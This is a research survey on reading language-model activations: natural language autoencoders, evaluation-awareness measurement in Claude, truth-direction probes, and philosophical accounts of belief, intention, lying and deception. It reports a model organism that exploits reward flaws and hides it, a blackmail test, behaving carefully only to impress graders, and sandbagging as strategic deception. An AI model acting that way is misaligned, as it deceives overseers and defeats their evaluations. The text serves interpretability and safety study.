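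For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues collected messages from nearly 400 games between human players. They tested each translation by giving it to a listener, along with two possible situations, and asking which one the speaker had been in. When they translated human messages into neuralese by matching beliefs, the listening network was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% when they matched messages that occurred in the same situations and 50% for guessing. Two networks that shared neuralese scored 85%, so matching beliefs worked better than matching situations, but the translations were still far from complete.

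This method also requires listing the situations a speaker might be in, which is feasible for a driving game but not for a language model. The result would depend on the list, just as Skyrms's measure of a signal's content depends on the choice of situations.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs no list of situations (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is a short English text.

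An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate of the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\big\|^2$$

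The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with better reconstructions as the reward, because its output consists of words, which cannot change by tiny amounts. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation among activations.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be in readable English. If the verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstructions would be just as good, just as Paul Revere's lantern code would have worked with the meanings of its signals swapped. In some early training runs, the explanations drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

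Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two constraints to keep the explanations readable. Before the main training, they trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus the text leading up to each activation and asked what a language model reading it must be "thinking about" to predict the next words. During the main training, they penalized the verbaliser for moving too far from the style it had learned. So when an explanation describes what a model suspects or expects, the vocabulary comes at least partly from Opus's guesses about such a model.

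The words in the explanations seem to have their ordinary English meanings. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Denamganaï found the same when a model outside the pair rewrote another NLA's explanations. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a different activation's explanation did. This is good evidence that "rabbit" in an explanation means rabbit, but it doesn't show that the activation is about rabbits.

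### Rabbits, rewards and tests

To show that explanations can reveal what influences a model's output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Claude's next line ended in "rabbit", and the explanation of the activation just before that line already mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

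The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, Claude gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the researchers concluded that they had changed a belief about the reward. However, the effect depended on small details of the set-up, and they couldn't readily reproduce it in the public version of Claude. It's also possible that the altered activation worked like an extra instruction that penalized even numbers.

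The results on evaluation awareness matter most for the test-marking state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, describes generating explanations for 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and using an automated grader to look for references to a test. A response counted as aware if at least one explanation referred to a test. This happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. It also happened in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned being tested in those runs. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

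These rates do not measure how confident Claude was that it was in a test. If each explanation triggered the grader independently, a rate of 0.6% per explanation would produce the 26%, because $1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$. Reading more tokens would raise the figure. The measure can also miss suspicions. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it in writing. Comparing the rates in tests and ordinary use is more informative than either rate alone, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

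They also tested NLAs on a model organism, a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. This one had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws. Without access to the model's training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

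### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that an explanation identifies the right activation, not that it describes that activation correctly. They give the analogy of a witness whose description lets the police find a suspect but whose account of what the suspect did is false.

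Suppose an explanation links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from those words alone. We could then delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might hardly change. In practice, the extra claim would probably affect the reconstruction, but the score would depend on whether it moved the reconstruction closer to the original activation, not on whether it was true.

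The design of an NLA supports this argument. The reconstructor is trained only to match the activation at one layer, and the score does not depend on what later layers do with that activation. Training therefore does not directly reward the verbaliser for describing the activation's effects correctly.

An explanation can also get much of its score by quoting the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without an explanation. It accounted for 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for an NLA that received activations from 12 tokens.

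Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between reconstruction and truth. When they deleted individual claims about the input text from explanations, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect this if the score rewarded closeness to the text, since true claims are usually the closest. They also point out that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which is hard to explain if training rewarded truth. None of the deleted claims was about what the model was doing or thinking.

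Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction quality distinguishes true explanations from false ones, using one released NLA for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. An activation's own explanation produced a better reconstruction than an explanation of an activation from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, the original produced the better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This second result covers 35 conversations and has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, so it is consistent with chance.

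In one conversation, the original explanation was that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the rival explanation differed only in having "copyright" in place of "trademark". On average, changing one claim in this way increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording the explanation made the reconstruction worse than introducing a false claim did.

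The experiment tested the score rather than the explanations, so the result doesn't mean that only 60% of an NLA's claims are true. The result may make the score look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true. NLAs often make false claims, and choosing between two false explanations would push the result toward 50%. Random word swaps gave results even closer to 50%, so the score may be slightly sensitive to truth. Still, a person who read the conversation would notice at once that it was about trademarks. If the score can barely detect errors like this, it gives us little reason to trust claims that nobody can check against the text.

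### Secret words and hidden knowledge

The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from models that researchers have given secrets. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) tests NLAs on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each model had three versions, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and all three received the same prompts, none of which contained these words. The NLAs' explanations named a model's own secret word at 12–25% of prompt positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

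Because the text was identical, the explanations must have depended on something besides the input. Their words could not have come from the verbalisers' own weights either, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained them on the original models, before those models contained any secrets. The auditing experiment did not rule out the verbaliser's weights as a source, because its verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained some information about the fictional study.

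The secret-word results show that NLAs can read information from activations that isn't in the text, but not that they can read whole propositions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and had an NLA explain the difference. They recovered most of the secret words this way, often from tokens that came before the user's message. But in most of the models, when a token's explanations named the word, they rarely mentioned secrecy. A reader who combines the word with the mention of secrecy will conclude that the model represents "my secret word is moon", even if the explanations contained only "moon" in one place and "secret" in another.

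Blasi Núñez and colleagues had less success with models that had learned to give harmful advice, where there was no single word to find. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well an auditor identified the change, NLAs averaged 2.67, another method of reading activation differences scored 3.55, and questioning the models scored 1.80.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could reveal information that a model's activations carry but the model cannot report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. Qwen3-8B's activations apparently carried this information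 in a form that its answers did not fully use.

The explanations were less helpful for identifying causes. In another evaluation, a misleading mark appeared next to a wrong answer, and an AI judge had to use the explanations to decide whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Scores on this task did not improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a maths answer fell later in training, even though reconstruction continued to improve. This supports Šekrst and Geld's view that better reconstruction does not guarantee a better description.

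Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a grader model rewarded accurate claims and penalized inaccurate ones. However, the grader could only check claims against the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones safety researchers most want to check.

Other translation methods do take account of an activation's effects. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which finds a vector for each candidate phrase and estimates that vector's effect on the model's final layer. It then ranks the phrases by how closely their effects match those of the activation. In one example, a model answered that Noor was the youngest in both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. Concept Lens produced the phrase "youngest person"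 for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. Gong and colleagues also replaced one concept's vector with another's and found that the model's answers shifted toward answers associated with the new concept. This result supports the labels better than reconstruction would, though the labels still name concepts rather than what the model represents as true.

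### What each test assumes

Most of these tests would be a good guide to content only if a particular theory were true:

| Test of a translation | What it rewards | Theory of content it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Match the listener's belief (Andreas and colleagues) | The same conclusions about the speaker's situation | Informational |
| Match the listener's action | The same response | Use-based |
| Rebuild the activation (NLA training) | Picking out the right vector | None |
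| Compare tests with ordinary use | Different explanations in the two settings | Informational |
| Edit the explanation and alter the activation | The expected change in output | Use-based |
| Match effects on the final layer (Gong and colleagues) | Similar effects on output | Use-based |
| Recover a secret that researchers gave the model | Agreement with what training put there | Teleosemantic |

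Reconstruction doesn't fit any theory of content because it can succeed even if the verbaliser's output identifies an activation without describing what it represents. For example, if the verbaliser gave every activation its own number, a reconstructor with a list matching numbers to activations could reconstruct each one perfectly.

The secret-word cases are convincing partly because several theories agree about them. The state carries information about the word, the model uses the word to give hints, and training rewarded the model for hinting at it. So we have good reason to say that the state represents the word, even without deciding between the theories. But nobody deliberately gave a model the state that marks tests, so we have no known answer to compare with its translation.

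### Which readings remain

Some of the explanations counted as evaluation awareness fit weaker readings of the test-marking state better than "I am being tested". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues quote "Consistent with swebench task format" for SWE-bench and an explanation describing a "GPQA-style question" for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both would be just as accurate if a student had pasted the question into an ordinary chat, so they support the reading "this text has benchmark formatting". The 26% rate on SWE-bench may therefore consist largely of cases in which Claude recognized a familiar kind of problem.

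The explanations from the blackmail test go further. One described the situation as "a safety evaluation context", which fits "I am being tested". Another described the scenario as feeling constructed to manipulate the model, which fits "this prompt is artificial" at least as well, since a malicious user could also construct such a scenario. The grader also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have reflected the topic of the conversation rather than the model's own situation.

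The other checks on the measure do not separate the readings either. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations the researchers tried. But one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a lab, which both changed the formatting and made the prompt seem less artificial. Strengthening a direction built from a prompt that announced a test raised the measure, but that direction could have any of several contents. As Šekrst and Geld argue, these checks show that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the NLA describes that state correctly.

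NLAs are also a poor way to judge whether the state means "text typical of benchmarks comes next". Their verbalisers learned from summaries of whatever would help a language model predict the next words, so they may describe an activation in terms of upcoming text even when the activation is not about text.

Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the part of an explanation that identifies an activation separately from the part that describes what the activation does, and treating the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. To test it with the method from the rabbit experiment, researchers could change an explanation from "this is a safety evaluation" to "this is a user's role-play" and alter the activation to match. Both situations are artificial, but only the first is an evaluation. If the model then stopped looking for graders but still treated the people in the scenario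 as invented, the original activation would probably mean more than "this prompt is artificial".

If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the reconstruction might not reflect the edit properly. In Denamganaï's experiments, changing one word moved the reconstruction by an average of 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. Researchers would first need to show that the same kind of edit works when they already know what the activation represents, as they do with the secret words.

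## From content to belief and intention

If an experiment like that succeeded, researchers would know that an activation means "this is a safety evaluation", but they would not know whether the model believes it.

### One content, several attitudes

A chatbot can represent that a bridge is closed without believing it. If it is helping someone plan a drive and believes the bridge is closed, it should suggest another route. But if the user asked how long the trip would take if the bridge were closed, the chatbot may only be supposing that it is. If the user pasted in a message from a brother who says the bridge is closed, the chatbot may be keeping track of what the brother thinks. Or the user may work for the highway department and want help closing the bridge, which makes the closure a goal.

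The content is the same in all four cases, and a probe for it might respond in each. The cases differ in how the chatbot uses that content. A chatbot that believed the bridge was closed should change its mind if it learns that cars are crossing, while one that was aiming to close the bridge should look for a way to stop them.

Chalmers also lists credence, or degree of belief, among the attitudes. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one-in-four chance of it. A direction might be strong only because the text keeps mentioning the topic, so its strength may not be a credence.

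### What theories of belief and intention add

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that a system believes something if it has an internal state with that content and the state plays the right causal role. The state has to combine with the system's goals and other beliefs to guide what it infers and does.

For dispositionalists, believing something is being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways, and no particular internal state is required. Schwitzgebel's example, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with that belief is disposed to call them hideous when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Beliefs are like personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain produces the outgoing behaviour,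 but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as much of an extravert, whatever was in their head. Interpretationists hold a closely related view, on which we attribute the beliefs that make the best sense of behaviour.

A direction in a network could therefore be a belief on the representationalist view, but on the other two views it could at most help explain why the system has a belief. All three views still require the system to act and reason as a believer would.

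Intention requires more than desire and belief. Someone might want to see a film and believe that it is showing tonight, but not have decided to go. Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention settles the question of whether to go. A person who intends to go stops deliberating and starts working out how to get there. They take a taxi if the bus doesn't come, and turn down a dinner invitation for the same evening. They may give up the plan if something important changes, but not whenever another option looks slightly better.

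### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for finding beliefs inside a model. They are looking for an internal tag that marks any sentence the model processes as true or false, and that the model then uses in producing its output. They look inside because the standard ways of measuring people's beliefs work badly on models. We can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them bet a dollar on either one, but a model can't collect the dollar and may have no desire for it.

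The marker should be accurate. To test this, researchers decode it on statements that they know to be true or false and that the model should have true beliefs about, such as where famous cities are. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. It would be fairer to ask only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to check. The test has to leave out disputed claims, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, although those are often the ones we would most like to know a model's view on.

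The marker should also be coherent. If it tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same tag to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent marker should not tag both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true.

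Uniformity means that the same way of decoding the marker works for every subject, including cities, numbers and plants. The test is to train a probe on one subject and try it on another. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this requirement as pragmatic. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then we couldn't read its beliefs on subjects where we don't already know the answers.

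Finally, the model has to use the marker as a believer would. In their example, a model advises someone who has to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on the marker. This is harder to test than the use of a grammatical feature, because the right effect depends on the model's goals. An honest and a dishonest adviser both do better with true beliefs, but they give different advice.

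All four criteria come in degrees, and none is enough alone. For example, a marker for "most people in the West believe this" would be accurate on a test about cities and fairly coherent. Even together, the criteria don't clearly separate belief from supposition. If the user says "suppose Paris were in Italy", a marker might follow the supposition for the rest of the conversation and guide every answer.

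### The search for a truth direction

The early attempts to find such a marker each relied mainly on one criterion. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which relies on coherence. For each question, researchers write one statement that answers yes and another that answers no. They then look for a probe whose probabilities for the two statements, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, make this quantity as small as possible on average:

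$$\big(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 50% every time. The method needs no labels, but a perfect score would stay perfect if we swapped "true" and "false" throughout. A probe could also score well by tracking many other properties that divide the statements into two groups.

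In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell instead relied on accuracy and trained probes on labelled statements such as "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Probes from contrast-consistent search also failed on negations. Neither method had found a marker of belief, because anyone who believes that penguins cannot fly should reject the claim that they can.

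Marks and Tegmark made the next major attempt, also in 2023. They found directions that separated true from false statements on several subjects, and showed that altering activations along them changed whether a model classified a statement as true. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with a classifier that used only the wording of the sentences. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time, while probes on two sizes of model were right 97% of the time. But when the training statements all used "larger than" and the test statements all used "smaller than", the probe was right only 7% of the time on the smaller model and 55% on the larger one.

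More recent work explains some of these failures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that failure on negations depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it also depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested them on negated statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes separated true negations from false ones almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Activations in these layers may reflect only the association between Paris and France, which is also present in "Paris is not in France". From the middle layers on, the probes handled negations well.

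Poulis and colleagues also found problems that choosing a better layer did not fix. The directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts, and failed when the model had to compute and store intermediate results, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions. Failure on hard sentences limits what we can learn from the probe, but it isn't strong evidence against belief, since a person who knows where every city is may have no view about the total before counting.

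There is good evidence that a single direction can separate true from false across a range of ordinary statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B and tested it on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. A random true statement outscored a random false one at least 94% of the time in every model, and fine-tuning did not weaken the direction. But when the threshold was strict enough that only 1% of false statements passed, typically only half of the true ones did.

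In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They mostly failed when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, but a probe trained on all the data together worked on this case too. So a direction can exist even if training on a single kind of truth doesn't find it.

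However, the general direction did poorly on the use criterion. Steering a model along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers, while steering it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model therefore relied on the subject-specific directions, which were not uniform, rather than on the most uniform one. No single direction in these experiments did well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

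The fictional statements raise a different doubt. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's novel, and probes trained on facts about the real world scored such statements as true. A person who knows the novel accepts the sentence as correct without believing that Frodo existed. The probes may therefore detect something like "this is the right thing to say here", which covers both believing and going along with a story.

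### Opposite day, and whose belief it is

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility more directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a factuality direction to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones, so the direction had apparently tracked which answer suited the conversation.

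They next included opposite-day examples in the training data to find a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was giving reversed answers. They found one, but it still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the power of chakras and finally called itself a god. By the end of these conversations, the direction still scored basic science correctly, but its scores had flipped for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly presented as a science-fiction story.

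These reversals could mean that the model changed its mind, that it was playing a character with different beliefs, or that the direction no longer marked factuality. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. They also found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, which gives some support to the third possibility.

If the model was playing a character, it isn't obvious whose beliefs the direction marks. An actor playing a man who thinks he is a god doesn't share that belief, and we can tell from how he behaves offstage. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that descriptions of a model as "merely role-playing" usually presuppose an agent who is playing the role. If there is no such agent, the only beliefs present may be the character's.

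Stable answers about basic science don't establish that there is an underlying believer, because a character who claims to be a god may also know that sound can't cross a vacuum. Better evidence would be a second internal state that continued to mark the ordinary answer to the disputed questions and still affected behaviour. For instance, the model might claim divine powers but never rely on them when a task depended on whether it had them.

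Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. The entities in two conversations can then hold opposite beliefs without contradiction, as two people can. This answer works well for most chats, but not all. Lampinen and colleagues also replayed a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, and the factuality scores began to swing back and forth. That single conversation had two characters, so identifying the conversation isn't enough to identify whose beliefs we are reading.

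Answers also change without role-play. Chalmers suggests that if a model's answer depends on how we word the question, the model has no definite belief on the subject, and compares this to people who half-believe something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* offers a different defence, that the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but say different things to different people. If so, the internal marker should stay the same while the answers change, but in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the marker changed too.

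### Does anything act on the beliefs?

In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations. Training selected for states that carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support reasoning that resembles our own, and mirror the structure of things such as colours. But belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these dispositions inconclusive.

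The best evidence that models have such dispositions comes from coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. They break a large job into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training may have produced competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

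The first two reasons are weak. An employee who is told to fix a bug can still intend to fix it, and people with severe amnesia have beliefs. The worry about a patchwork is more serious, because we explain an action by a desire only if the same desire would lead to other suitable actions in other circumstances. But an agent that finds another method when its first attempt fails does much of what Bratman requires for intention. So there is better evidence that coding agents have short-term intentions than that they have lasting desires.

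A written plan is not enough to show that a model has an intention, since the model could be writing one just because people usually do. To test for an intention, researchers could change a step in the plan and see whether the model's actions change with it. They could also block a step and see whether the model finds another way to the same goal.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that real belief involves conscious experience, such as feeling surprised when things turn out otherwise, and that we may not be able to tell whether an AI system has any. To avoid the question, he introduces "belief\*", which requires only the right behaviour and the right transitions between states. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it

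- consistently says so when asked
- often says so, or something that fits it, when the fact is relevant to something else
- rarely denies it or claims not to know
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
- keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded in the same answer that the element was cobalt. The model didn't believe\* either answer, though it is now old and its mistakes show little about newer models. Belief\* also helps explain what robots do. If someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot put in a drawer, the robot will go to the drawer, and the simplest explanation is that it believes\* the pills are still there.

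Chalmers's generalized attitudes serve the same purpose, and he has since proposed "quasi-beliefs" for language models. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is exactly what interpretationists say a belief is. However, Chalmers offers this only as a definition of a new term, not as a theory of belief.

An obvious objection is that this changes the subject, because showing that a model meets an invented definition doesn't show that it believes anything. Schwitzgebel largely accepts this. He says that such systems are at best in-between cases of believers in our present language, but that people will find it hard to keep the asterisk in speech and the meaning of "belief" will probably shift.

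Whether belief\* is enough depends on what we want to conclude. We can use it to predict where the robot will go, but not to tell whether the robot can be hurt or deserves blame, which may depend on consciousness. A thinner notion can also leave out too much. A thermostat has a generalized attitude to the temperature, but nothing in the thermostat corresponds to the difference between believing that the room is cold and supposing that it is. To be useful for safety research, a substitute for belief has to preserve that difference.

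### From "represents a test" to "believes this is a test"

Suppose the test-marking state does mean "I am being tested". The same distinctions apply as with the closed bridge. A user might ask what the model would do if this were a test, or mention a colleague who is convinced that it is one, and the state could be strong in both conversations. If the model only supposes that it is being tested, the supposition should affect its answer to the hypothetical question, but not how carefully it then deletes the user's real files. If the model is representing the colleague's view, it should act on that view only if it has some reason to trust the colleague.

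Researchers could also combine the test-marking state with a truth direction. Following the method of Lampinen and colleagues, they could ask the model whether it is being tested, supply the answer "yes" or "no", and see which answer scores as more factual. If the model is only supposing that it is in a test, the state might be strong while "no" still scores higher. If the model believes it is in a test, "yes" should score higher, and the answer with the same meaning should still score higher when the researchers reword or negate the question. Asking the question may itself strengthen the state, so they would also have to ask it in ordinary conversations for comparison.

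A high score for "yes" would still not be enough to show that the model itself holds the belief, because the factuality direction also changes with the role a model is playing. If a user sets up a game in which the model is a robot undergoing its final inspection, "yes" may score higher because it is true of the robot. The belief would then belong to the character, and the model might act on it only within the game. Researchers could check by giving the model an unrelated real task during the game, such as sending an email, and seeing whether it handles the task as if someone were grading it.

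Saying that the model "intends to behave well because this is a test" is a stronger claim still. A state that makes the model cautious could just trigger a habit. If the model has an intention, it should keep pursuing its goal when one method fails. Suppose the model normally checks for a backup before it deletes anything, and researchers disable the backup tool. A model with only the habit might try the tool, get an error and delete the files anyway. A model that intends to look careful should find another way to do so, perhaps by asking for permission or copying the files first. It should also avoid undermining that goal, for example by leaving a careless command in a log that graders will read.

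This wouldn't show that the model behaves well *because* it believes it is in a test, since a model that cares about the user's files would take the same precautions. But a model that took them to impress the graders should stop once it learns that the test has ended and nobody will read the log, whereas a model that wanted to protect the files should continue.

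## Lying and deception: what they require and what detectors measure

A model that is careful only in order to impress its graders gives them a false picture of how it behaves in ordinary use. Developers would like to detect this deception from the model's activations. To judge whether a detector can do this, we need to know what it should detect, because false statements aren't always lies, and a model can try to deceive without making any.

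### Falsehoods, lies and deception

A falsehood is a false statement, whatever the speaker believes. A chatbot that gives a museum's old opening hours has stated a falsehood, but its information may simply be out of date.

To lie is to assert something you believe to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates the role of belief with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the comrade is somewhere else. By chance, the comrade is in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied, even though what he said was true.

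The traditional definition adds that a liar must intend the listener to believe the statement, but some philosophers reject this condition. In an example from Thomas Carson, a dean punishes students for cheating only if they confess. A student who cheated and knows this denies it without expecting the dean to believe him, and the denial still seems to be a lie. In place of the intention, Roy Sorensen and Don Fallis require only that the speaker assert the statement. Actors and novelists are not lying on this view because they don't assert what they say or write.

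People can also deceive without lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She went out with him last night, but she answers only that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is mainly about strategic deception, which is an attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities because it expects developers will then deploy it.

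These three things presuppose different contents and attitudes:

| | What must have content | Attitudes required |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The statement | None |
| Lie | The statement and the speaker's belief | Belief that the statement is false |
| Strategic deception | The speaker's beliefs and goals, including beliefs about what the audience thinks | A goal, and an intention to cause a false belief |

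A perfect lie detector would therefore flag the student but not Mary, and a perfect detector of strategic deception would do the reverse.

### Deception without intention

Biologists also describe some animals as deceptive without supposing that they intend anything. Some female fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, discusses a definition of deception by Brian Skyrms that covers such cases. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

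Skyrms's definition could apply to a neural network even if it has no beliefs. Suppose an AI system is safe with probability 0.8. If it is safe, it always signals "safe". If it is unsafe, it signals "safe" half the time and otherwise stays silent. A developer who knows all this and receives the signal should believe that the system is safe with probability

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.889.$$

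The signal lowers the developer's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.111. This change moves the developer closer to the truth if the system is safe, but misleads the developer if it is unsafe.

Suppose the developer gains 1 point by deploying a safe system and loses 6 by deploying an unsafe one. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the probability that the system is safe is above 6/7, or about 0.857. The developer will deploy the system after receiving the signal, but would not have done so without it. If deployment benefits an unsafe system, its signal meets Skyrms's definition of deception.

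The developer still does better by acting on the signal than by ignoring it. Of 100 such systems, the developer deploys 80 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones, scoring 80 − 60 = 20 points, compared with zero for deploying none. The deception can therefore continue even if the developer knows exactly how often it happens.

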